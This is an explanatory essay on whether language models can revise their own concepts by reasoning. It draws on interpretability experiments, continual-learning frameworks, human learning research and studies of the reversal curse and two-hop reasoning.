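# Can Language Models Revise Their Own Concepts by Reasoning, and What Would Self-Improvement Require of Training?

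## What would it mean for a model to revise its own representations?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and if the question is hard, it can first write out the steps that lead to the answer. Some of the conclusions it reaches this way may not appear in any of its training text. A person who works something out like that may go on to see other matters differently. It is far from obvious that this happens to a model, because the numbers that make up the model ordinarily don't change when it writes down a conclusion.

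Researchers are interested in whether models can revise their own concepts by reasoning, partly because this would be one route to recursive self-improvement. That is roughly the prospect of AI systems that improve AI systems, with each improved system making the next improvement. A model that can only write down its conclusions needs something else, usually more training, to incorporate them lastingly.

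### How a model answers and how it learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's guide to the subject, explains that the weights start out random and that training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. What a model has learned at any moment is stored in its weights.

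Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes from its weights and the input text, so they differ for every text. The network computes them in stages, called layers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this process in its paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer it encodes the model's prediction of the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The model adds that token to its context, which is all the text available to it, and runs again.

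A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out in one. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which writer received the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year. If the model immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it presumably combined two facts inside the forward pass, which is an example of what Evans calls out-of-context reasoning. Or the model may first write that Swift was born in 1989, and every later forward pass can then use that date.

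Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an update rule adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more likely. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data that the developers have chosen, such as examples of good answers to users. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, may reflect what human raters preferred, or it may come from a verifier, a check outside the model such as a test suite that runs the model's code.

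After training, the developers freeze the weights and release the model. The weights stay the same while people use it, so, as Transformer points out, praising a chat model for a good answer doesn't change them. Models do change over time, but Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this as happening in separate, controlled phases. A company may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and replace the old one with it.

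### What a representation is, and how to find one

A concept in a model would have to be some sort of representation, meaning a pattern in the weights or activations that stands for something and that the model uses in producing its output. The requirement that the model use the pattern is important. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and finds three levels of strictness. On the loosest, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents that thing, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. On the middle level, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a format that the rest of the system could work with. The signals that leave the retina don't meet the format condition. They contain the identity of the object in view, but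 the brain has to process them much further before it can easily read that identity off. On the strictest level, the state must actually affect what the system does.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these levels, since each suits a different kind of research. For revision, though, the strictest level is the one to use, because if a pattern changes but nothing in the model uses it, the model's answers will stay the same.

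*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar standard for language models, proposed by the philosopher Harding. Under this standard, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper drops the third condition, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring reliable success within a particular domain, so accuracy and error alone do not explain much. The possibility of error still matters for revision, because a model can hardly correct a concept that could not have been wrong.

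Researchers look for representations by probing and by steering. To probe a model, they record its activations on many texts and fit a simple formula that predicts some property of each text from them, such as whether it is in Spanish. If the formula predicts well, the activations contain that information in a fairly accessible form, but the model may not use it. To steer a model, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output.

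Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain account of the same research, describes experiments that changed Claude's answers by replacing one representation with another. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activations that on average makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. They then gave Claude a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. This alone didn't show that Claude was using the pattern, but when the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent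 and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Claude was therefore using a single representation to answer four different questions, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by having a concept.

The method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The research paper calls the tool imperfect and approximate. Failing to find a concept this way is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. A successful swap is much better evidence that it is present, but only for the tasks on which someone has tried it.

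### Where a change can sit, and how long it lasts

Tavrium is an imaginary alloy that no model can have read about. A chemist tells a model in a chat that tavrium is toxic, then asks whether a tavrium cup is safe to drink from.

The first place this can make a difference is the activations. As the model reads the question, its activations at the word "tavrium" may represent something like "poisonous", and later layers can combine that with "cup" and "drink". These activations are specific to the processing of that one text. If the model is separately given only the question about the cup, it will have no basis for an answer.

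The second place is the context. The chemist's sentence stays in the conversation, so if she asks about the cup twenty messages later, the model can still read her warning. This can work even in a long conversation, since several companies' models accept one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. But a new chat starts without the sentence.

An external store gets around this. The software surrounding the model writes "tavrium is toxic" into a file or database and puts the note back into the context in a later chat. The memory features of chat products work this way, and current agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) more or less do too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes Claude Cowork and Codex as relying on predefined workflows for memory and skills, within which the agent has some choice about what experience to keep and reuse. This method depends on the software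 retrieving the right note at the right time. If a user asks about a certain brand of cup without mentioning tavrium, the software may never fetch the warning.

Finally, someone can change the weights by training the model on the fact. If the training works, the model can answer the question about the cup in any conversation without a note. The change lasts until further training disturbs it. This is a real risk, because new training can overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, adapting through the context alone is quick and takes few resources but typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights, while weight updates can cause forgetting and a loss of plasticity, the capacity to go on learning.

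*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, arranges these possibilities on a scale of continual learning, which means continuing to acquire knowledge and skill after the main training has ended. A CL0 system is frozen and treats every query independently, so whatever happens in its activations ends with the query. At CL1, information builds up in the context during a session and is lost when the session ends. At CL2, the weights stay fixed, but an external store carries over between sessions. At CL3, the system's own parameters, such as its weights, change in response to what it encounters after release. A product may combine several of these levels.

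A system's answer to an input *x* is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is everything in its internal state that past experience could have altered, including earlier messages, stored notes and weights. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same input always gives the same distribution over answers. The levels differ in which part of *z* can change and when it resets.

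Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and a company's release of a new version from the scale, because neither is a continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. So if a developer reads the chemist's chat and trains the warning into the next model, the system does not count as CL3, even though the change is in the weights and may last for years. Saying that a model has revised *itself* makes two separate claims, one about where the change is held and one about who brought it about.

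### Stating, storing and using a conclusion

Suppose now that nobody tells the model about the cup. It reads that tavrium dissolves in acid and that dissolved tavrium is poisonous, and it writes in its chain of thought that people should not drink coffee from a tavrium cup. The model has stated a conclusion, but it may not have stored it, and it may not use it when the next person asks about tomato soup in a tavrium pot.

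What a model says about something can differ from what it does with it, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked simply to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The edit changed some uses of the information but not all of them. A conclusion that a model reaches by reasoning could likewise affect some of its behavior and not the rest.

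A model may also store a representation without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the response, and flexibly deployable if it also does so in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. They call it inert if a researcher can decode it but the model does not use it. They had models read long sequences of words that traced paths through a hidden grid or line. The activations came to mirror the hidden layout, but the open models they tested still did badly on simple tasks that required using it. A probe would therefore have detected a new representation that was of little use to the models.

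In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes instead distinguishes between information and knowledge. He argues that discussion of continual learning in language models focuses too much on losing track of information and too little on failing to build new knowledge, by which he means "wholly new ways of conceptualizing and navigating the world". His examples are what AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, has learned after a million games, and what a person has learned after twenty years in a new career. He says no system of scratchpads would let a fifteen-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

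Learning that tavrium is toxic adds a piece of information, whereas a new way of thinking would be something like coming to regard a vessel as an ingredient of whatever it holds. A model that had made this change would start to generate questions about the glaze on a plate, the lining of a can and the solder in a water pipe, without mentioning tavrium.

A commenter on the post was not persuaded. Imagine, the commenter wrote, an agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up whenever it is needed. Is that continual learning? Byrnes replied that it was not what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that he had no opinion on whether to use the term for it. The commenter came back with a harder case: such an agent could conceivably fill its database with the usable knowledge of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and by Byrnes's standard even that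 would not be real learning. The objection has some force. Byrnes describes a difference that most people will recognise, but pointing at AlphaZero and at experts does not tell an observer how to sort a doubtful case. It also seems wrong to settle the matter by looking at where the change is kept. A note that says "treat the vessel as an ingredient" might lead a model to ask about the can lining, and a model with the tavrium fact trained into its weights might not. (Byrnes himself doubts that a model with fixed weights could do anything like this for a whole new field of science.)

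A revision is a change in a representation that alters how the model handles cases it has not met, and it is lasting if it survives the end of the context. To test for one, we can first ask the model the questions about plates, cans and pipes. We then let it reason about tavrium until it arrives at the general point, and ask again with fresh cases that share the principle but none of the wording. Finally, we clear the context and ask a third time, to see whether the change remains when the model can no longer see its reasoning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) has a related design, in which a system works through a sequence of problems and earns credit for using earlier ones to do better on later ones, by any mechanism. But a system there can also learn from feedback, so a good score would not show that reasoning caused the improvement. A test of reasoning must give the model nothing from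 outside except time to think between the first and second rounds of questions.

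## What happens in people when they work out a consequence?

People who complain that a language model learns nothing from its own reasoning are comparing it with people, who they assume change when they work out a consequence. They seldom check whether this is true of people. There is also an old puzzle about how reasoning could teach a person anything at all.

### The scandal of deduction

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In the early 1950s, the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. On this measure, a statement with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so an unlikely statement carries a lot of information and a statement that could not be false carries none. If premises P entail a conclusion C, then C is true in every situation in which P is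 true, so "P and C" is exactly as probable as P alone and carries the same amount of information. Someone who already believes the premises therefore gains zero bits by drawing the conclusion, even if it takes a mathematical proof to reach it.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973). The standard logics of knowledge, which his earlier work helped to found, have a related problem because they treat a person as knowing everything that her knowledge entails. Under these logics, anyone who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

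People don't automatically see everything that follows from what they believe. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives an example in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024). If everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and her neighbor Sarah loves Taylor Swift, then Donald Trump loves Kamala Harris. Hardly anyone sees this immediately, though the steps are short. Sarah loves someone, so everyone, including Harris, loves Sarah. Harris therefore loves someone, so everyone, including Trump, loves Harris.

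Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction can't increase depth information, but it can increase surface information, which is roughly what a reasoner can get out of some statements while considering only a limited number of individuals together. A person who thinks only about Sarah and Swift can't reach the conclusion about Trump until she also considers Harris and then Trump. But many deductions are hard even though they introduce no new individuals. A seating puzzle with thirty either-or clues about the same few guests can take a whole evening, yet its solution would be uninformative by Hintikka's measure. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi made this objection in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009).

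### What thinking changes

The psychologist Lombrozo uses "learning by thinking" to mean gaining knowledge or an ability without new input, by explaining, simulating, comparing or reasoning. She argues that this is possible because two representations can contain the same information but differ in what a mind can do with them. She compares this with Roman and Arabic numerals. XLVIII and 48 are the same number, but the last digit of 48 shows that it is even, and the usual method of adding in columns works only with Arabic numerals.

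Her everyday example is a driver who knows that it is Wednesday and that she should not park in a certain campus lot on Wednesdays, but has not connected the two facts. Once she does, she can turn left instead of right, allow ten minutes to walk back to her car, and warn a colleague. She now has a representation she can use in steering, planning and conversation, though she has learned nothing new about the parking rules. Being usable in all these ways is close to what the strictest definitions of "representation" require of a model.

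People don't draw every conclusion as soon as they have the premises. According to Lombrozo, this is because a person's beliefs have endless implications, mistakes would spread through them, and the person can't tell in advance which ones she will need. People have limited time and memory, so they work things out when they need them. An artificial system with far more resources, or with a very narrow job, might need to do less of this. Lombrozo still thinks current models learn by thinking, and she quotes GPT-4 denying that 420 is 60% of 700, doing the multiplication, and then correcting itself. But the correction didn't change GPT-4's weights, so it could make the same mistake in a new chat.

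Some of the studies Lombrozo reviews come fairly close to isolating the effect of thought. People overestimate how well they understand a zipper or a microwave, and lower their estimate after trying to explain one. In another study, participants worked through thought experiments about force and motion. Some of these drew out intuitions that agree with Newton, and others drew out the mistaken idea that a moving object carries a supply of force that runs down. Many participants held both. On a later set of questions they were less likely to give answers based on the mistaken idea, presumably because they had noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it.

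The best-known experiments concern students who explain material to themselves. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) asked eight students to think aloud while studying worked examples in mechanics, then gave them problems to solve. The more successful half had spent much more of their time explaining the examples to themselves. But the study was small and didn't control who explained, so the result could simply mean that good students like explaining. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and other colleagues therefore asked fourteen eighth-graders to explain each line of a passage about the circulation of the blood, while ten others read the passage twice. The explainers improved by 32 percent from a test before the reading to one after it, and the rereaders by 22 percent. Lombrozo adds that, in this line of research, explaining helps most on problems that go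 beyond the material the students have studied.

The effect shows up on new cases, as the effect of a revision should. But it is modest, since the rereaders gained about two-thirds as much. The text also contained a good deal that the students had not known, so the experiment measures how much explaining adds to reading, not what thought can do alone.

Thinking also goes wrong. In one study that Lombrozo describes, people judged arguments without knowing that they had made some of them earlier in the session. They rejected about two-thirds of their own bad arguments but accepted the rest. Learners who look for an explanation may also settle on a pattern that has exceptions and apply it too widely. Lombrozo accepts that nothing guarantees a true conclusion, but she argues that even a false explanation can help, for instance by leading someone to notice that two of their beliefs conflict.

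When people do accept a correct idea, the old one tends to stay. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements were true on both a childhood and a scientific view, such as that the moon goes round the earth, and others only on the scientific view, such as that the earth goes round the sun. In all ten fields tested, the students were slower and less accurate on the second kind, although they had learned the science years before. A person can evidently revise a belief and use the new one correctly in an exam while the old one still interferes with their judgments.

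### Using old concepts and gaining a new one

The driver in the parking example already had the concepts of Wednesday and of a parking lot, and only had to combine two beliefs. Acquiring a concept that she could not have used before would be a bigger change. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, whose work Lombrozo discusses, thought that children move toward this by redescribing what they already know. At first, a child can use the knowledge only within a procedure, such as a routine for building something with blocks. She then represents it in a form that other parts of her mind can use, and eventually in one that she can put into words. This makes her knowledge much more flexible, but it is less clear that it gives her a concept she did not already have in some form.

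Susan Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do gain such concepts, and number is her main example. Babies have one system that tracks up to three or four separate objects and another that estimates larger quantities. With the second they can tell eight dots from sixteen but not eight from nine, so neither system can represent exactly seven.

A two-year-old learns to recite "one, two, three, four" the way she might learn a nonsense rhyme. If an adult asks her for one toy fish, she hands over one, but if the adult asks for two or five, she grabs a handful. Some months later she can reliably give two, and some months after that, three. Then, usually between three and a half and four, she works out how counting gives the size of a set, and she can hand over five, six or seven.

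Carey calls the process behind this last step bootstrapping. For a long time, the higher number words are placeholders, and the child knows little about "six" except that it comes after "five". Meanwhile, she learns what the first three words mean. She notices that each step from one of these words to the next goes with one more object in the set, and she guesses that the same holds for the rest of the list. The placeholders then have meanings, and she can think about exactly seven things, which she could not have done with either of the systems she was born with.

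Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield argue in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006) that the child's experience with one, two and three can't explain the guess by itself, because it fits both the ordinary numbers and a system that starts again from the beginning after some higher number. If she settles on the ordinary numbers, she must already have had something that favored them. There is also evidence that the step is less sudden than Carey's account suggests. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) tested children who could already count out sets correctly, and found that many could not say which number results when someone adds one object to a set of known size. These children had learned a working procedure without yet learning the general fact that, according to Carey, made it possible.

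The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could learn a fundamentally new concept. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued, roughly, that to learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and test that hypothesis against examples. Someone learning the word "seven" must at some point consider the hypothesis that it applies to sets of exactly seven things. To do that, she must be able to think about exactly seven things, so she already has the concept. On this view, she can learn which word goes with the concept, and she can build complex concepts from simple ones, but she can't learn a concept that she had no means of expressing.

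Carey replies that the first premise is false. While the child learns the list, she does not have the meaning of "seven" in mind as a hypothesis. The word is at first a placeholder, whose role comes from its place among the other words, and the child only later connects the whole structure to quantities. Fodor's supporters can answer that this only postpones the problem, because to make that connection the child must be able to represent the quantities.

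Another reply concedes more to Fodor. Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2012) wrote a computer model of a child who starts with a few simple operations on sets and the ability to define a procedure in terms of itself. Given examples of number words in use, the model passes through stages much like those of real children and ends with a rule that covers the whole count list. In one sense it never gained the power to express anything new, since its starting operations could already be combined to form that rule. But this seems to matter little, because a programming language can already express every program that will ever be written in it, and a computer still can't run a program until someone writes it.

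This second reply is enough for the question of whether a reasoner can revise its own representations. A revision has to change how the reasoner handles new cases, and combining old parts in a new way can do that. Fodor's argument would count against the stronger claim that reasoning can give a mind ideas it originally had no means of expressing. A more important limit here is that the child in Carey's example doesn't arrive at the concept of seven by reasoning alone. Adults teach her the list of number words, count things in front of her and correct her for more than a year. If number is the model case of conceptual change, then such change in people relies heavily on outside help.

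### Told that A is B

People in the AI debate often assume a much quicker process. One example comes from the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. The post is about the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI might suddenly become much more generally capable while the measures that had kept it in line with human wishes stopped working. Pope had argued that humanity's jump in ability came from culture, which let each generation keep part of what the last had learned. He said AI systems already carry their learning forward, so they have no such jump ahead of them.

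A commenter named Thane rejected the last step. He wrote that when a person proves a theorem, she can show it to someone else, who grasps it and uses it without repeating the proof. When a model proves a theorem and its developers train it on the proof, he argued, it gets better at going through that derivation, but it would need many examples of the theorem correctly applied to use it freely. As evidence, he cited the reversal curse, the finding in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* that a model trained on a statement in one direction may be unable to answer the question in the other. He said that a person told that A is B would instantly update her model of the world so that "B is A" was obvious.

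Several people doubted that humans work like this. One of them memorizes definitions with flashcards and has to practice going both from term to definition and from definition to term, or else does "really terribly" in the direction they skipped. Thane accepted that fluent use takes practice, but said that a person who hears a new definition immediately has some idea of where it might apply, even without practice. When someone replied that the flashcard user's account underestimated how much carries over between the two directions, the flashcard user gave their one example, memorizing the Greek letters, and recalled that about 20% of what they learned in one direction had carried over to the other.

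Another commenter gave the example of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. Anyone who has just read that fact can name either person when given the other. The commenter could do so while writing, but expected to forget who she was within a month and guess that she was a character from *Desperate Housewives*. Remembering the fact would take several well-spaced repetitions. On this view, Thane made the wrong comparison, because a model can also easily reverse a fact in its context. A model that learned the fact in training should be compared with a person who must answer from long-term memory.

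Laboratory work on memory partly supports this objection. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorized long series of nonsense syllables for his book *Memory* (1885), found that relearning a series in the same order the next day saved him about a third of the work. Learning it backwards saved about 12 percent, so he had retained something of the reverse order, but much less than of the forward order.

People recall pairs of items differently from long series. Michael Kahana reviews the evidence in *Associative Symmetry and Memory Theory* (2002) and finds that people who study pairs of familiar words recall the second from the first about as well as the first from the second. This is more favorable to Thane than the flashcard story is. Both can be true if the difficulty with flashcards comes from unfamiliar items. A learner who sees an unfamiliar term can often recall its meaning, but when she sees the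 meaning, she has to produce a term she may barely know.

After a month, the commenter in the Pfeiffer example would probably also fail to name Tom Cruise's mother. That is ordinary forgetting, which affects both directions, whereas a model with the reversal curse answers well in one direction and badly in the other. So the example is good evidence against instant and lasting updating, but it does little to show that people have the same one-way learning as models.

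People can use a new fact or conclusion flexibly within seconds, while they have it in mind. Lasting changes in belief form more slowly and are often incomplete, and an older belief may compete with the new one for years. But a person keeps some trace of an afternoon's thinking without anybody deciding to train her on it, while a model with fixed weights and no external store keeps none. A fair test would compare a model that has a fact in its context with a person who has just read it, and compare a model trained on the fact with that person a month later.

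## Does training on a fact also teach what follows from it?

Developers who train a model on a fact usually want it to learn what follows from that fact too. For example, a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" should be able to say what language people speak in John Doe's city, even though this wasn't stated in training. Models can often make this inference, but they fail at others that look just as easy. Whether a conclusion follows logically from a fact is a poor predictor of whether the model will reach it.

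These inferences are examples of out-of-context reasoning, in which the reasoning steps don't appear in the context. Evans includes probabilistic reasoning as well as logical deduction, and says the reasoning could happen in the forward pass, after somebody asks a question, or partly during training. For the question about Taylor Swift's birth year, it presumably happens in the forward pass. But if an unstated fact would make thousands of training examples easier to predict, the update rule may build that fact into the weights during training, and the model only has to report it later. Researchers often can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it, so many use invented facts in their experiments.

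### Why facts don't reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on facts about fictional celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that nothing from pre-training could help. In the training data, the name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others. When given the description of a celebrity whose name had always come first, a model was no more likely to produce that name than random words.

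The usual shorthand for this, that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A", can mislead. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inference. The inverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", but "a robin is a bird" has no such inverse. A model that reversed every sentence it read would make false inferences, such as "a bird is a robin".

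A small calculation shows why ordinary training has this effect. Suppose a model must choose between the names Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. It turns the prompt "Alice's husband is" into two activations, 1 and 0, and the prompt "Bob's wife is" into 0.1 and 1, so the two prompts overlap slightly. Each name has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first activation plus the second weight times the second activation. To get a name's probability, the model raises *e* to the power of that name's score and divides the result by the sum of the results for all four names. All the weights start at zero, so every name has a probability of 25% after either prompt.

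Now we train the model once on "Alice's husband is Bob". The standard update changes each weight by

step size × (target − probability) × activation,

where the target is 1 for the correct name and 0 for the others. With a step size of 2, Bob's first weight rises by 2 × (1 − 0.25) × 1 = 1.5. The first weight of every other name falls by 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. The second weights stay at zero, because the second activation was 0.

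| Prompt, after the update | Bob's score | Score of each other name | Probability of the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's husband is" | 1.5 | −0.5 | Bob: 71% (was 25%) |
| "Bob's wife is" | 0.15 | −0.05 | Alice: 24% (was 25%) |

The update almost triples the probability of Bob given Alice but slightly lowers the probability of Alice given Bob, because Alice appeared in the update only as part of the question and as one of the wrong answers. After "Bob's wife is", the model assigns Alice exactly the same probability as Carol or Dan.

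A real model has many layers, and training also changes its activations, so it could in principle behave differently. But Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a similar result for a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with a single layer. Under their assumptions, a model trained only on forward facts until it has mastered them gives the correct name exactly the same score as the other candidates on the reverse question.

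Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated which part of such remedies makes them work. In its experiments, models saw most facts in both directions, so they could have learned that the relation was reversible, but saw the remaining facts only forwards. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still got close to 0% of these remaining facts right in reverse. Two methods that hide words during training did better. In one, the model fills in hidden words using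 the text on both sides. In the other, an ordinary language model reads a copy of the sentence with gaps in it, then predicts the full sentence. On the invented celebrities, the two methods scored 86% and 45%, respectively. When the training never hid the name that came first, so the model never had to supply it, the score fell to 0% on all three datasets where the researchers tried this.

*Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reported that BERT, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, is immune to the reversal curse. Its training sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other, so BERT gets practice in both directions.

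Even the models that could answer both a forward question and its reverse seemed to store the fact as two entries, one for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answered the two questions and found them far apart. In the ordinary language model, a probe trained on the difference between these activations could not distinguish it from the difference between two unrelated facts. The probe could only detect linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link. But if the model does store two entries, correcting one would not necessarily correct the other, which would be a problem for any model trying to revise its beliefs.

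### Combining two facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can combine two facts, whereas reversal needs only one. The experiment used 693 sets of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings.

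The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o this way. All four learned the separate facts and could generally answer the new questions that combined them if they first wrote out who Russ's spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible reason is that a forward pass goes through the layers in order. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, it finds Hay only after passing the layer that stores where she was born. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into later ones, which made almost no difference. Rewarding the model's activations for representing Hay partway through the question didn't help either. Also, if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order,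 so the models should have scored around 50%.

Other changes did help. Models could sometimes answer without writing anything first when both facts came from the same training document or were both in the prompt. More surprisingly, they could combine a new fact with an old one. The researchers taught Llama 3 that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly. It could hardly have memorized these answers, since nobody had written about Nadia before. But it would have scored more than three times as high if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both.

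Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem is the middle term. "Hay" is an output when the model learns who Russ married, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. The internal pattern that leads the model to say "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up facts about Hay. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it back as input. The same mismatch could also explain why old facts are easier to use. Scala appears in many positions in pre-training, so the model has had practice with it as both input and output. Balesni and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and leave the difference between old and new facts for future work.

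These models date from 2024 or earlier. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found signs that the performance gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps is narrowing in larger models, though a model may have memorized some of those answers. Evans calls Ryan Greenblatt's recent blog posts on multi-hop reasoning a notable update on past work. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about what the newest models can do in one forward pass. Even a perfect score on real facts would not show that a model can combine two facts it has just learned separately in fine-tuning.

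### Inferring something that no sentence states

The models in these experiments learned each fact from explicit statements. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) instead spread the evidence for a fact across thousands of examples, none of which revealed the fact on its own. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", one of which was Paris. To make the places harder to identify, they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added some error to the distances.

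The model named the right city 56% of the time on average, with none of the distances in its context and without writing out any reasoning. The training examples never mentioned countries or food, but when the model had to choose a food eaten in City 50337 from among foods of neighboring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

The fine-tuned model probably worked out the cities during training. A model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed to identify the cities when given up to 200 of the examples in its context, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have been recalling distances and doing the geometry when asked. The comparison favors fine-tuning a little, since fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples per city, but increasing the number in context from 10 to 200 had hardly helped. Letting the model reason in writing about the examples in its context might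 have made a large difference, but the researchers did not allow this.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models that saw only the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name could often write its definition if it was simple, such as *x* + 14. They could also work backwards from an output to an input, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models already knew how to invert functions in general, whereas nothing about the name Daphne Barrington connects it with a particular film. In another task, models learned a coin's bias from individual flips. In 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell from the models' answers whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8.

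The results were unreliable, though. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned function to the output of another, and it often failed to identify a mixture of two unnamed functions. In the Paris experiment, GPT-3.5 already had a rich concept of the city, and training attached a new label to it. This changed its answers to a wide range of new questions, so it counts as a revision, but it isn't evidence that training on scattered examples can produce a concept the model never had.

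### How a model uses a stored fact

A fact can only affect new answers if other parts of the model retrieve it and use it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, call the parts involved extractive structures. In the earlier example, "John Doe lives in Tokyo", fine-tuning stores the link between John Doe and Tokyo in "informative components". When someone asks what language is spoken in John Doe's city, upstream components process the question and supply "John Doe" in a form that retrieves Tokyo. Downstream components then use knowledge from pre-training to get from Tokyo to Japanese.

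Feng and colleagues tested this on the open model OLMo 7B with 20 cities and 20 invented people. They fine-tuned the model on which city each person lived in, then tested whether it could name the language spoken there. They ranked the possible answers by probability, counting the top answer as 0, so guessing would give the right language an average rank of about 9.5. After fine-tuning, its average rank was 0.00. When the researchers reset the early and middle layers to their values before fine-tuning, the average rank rose to 8.40. Resetting the late layers made no difference.

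They did the same for a case where the model has to use the new fact last. It learned which invented person was associated with each city, then had to name the person associated with the city containing a certain landmark. This time, resetting the late layers moved the right answer from an average rank of 1.80 to 6.30, while resetting the earlier layers barely changed its rank.

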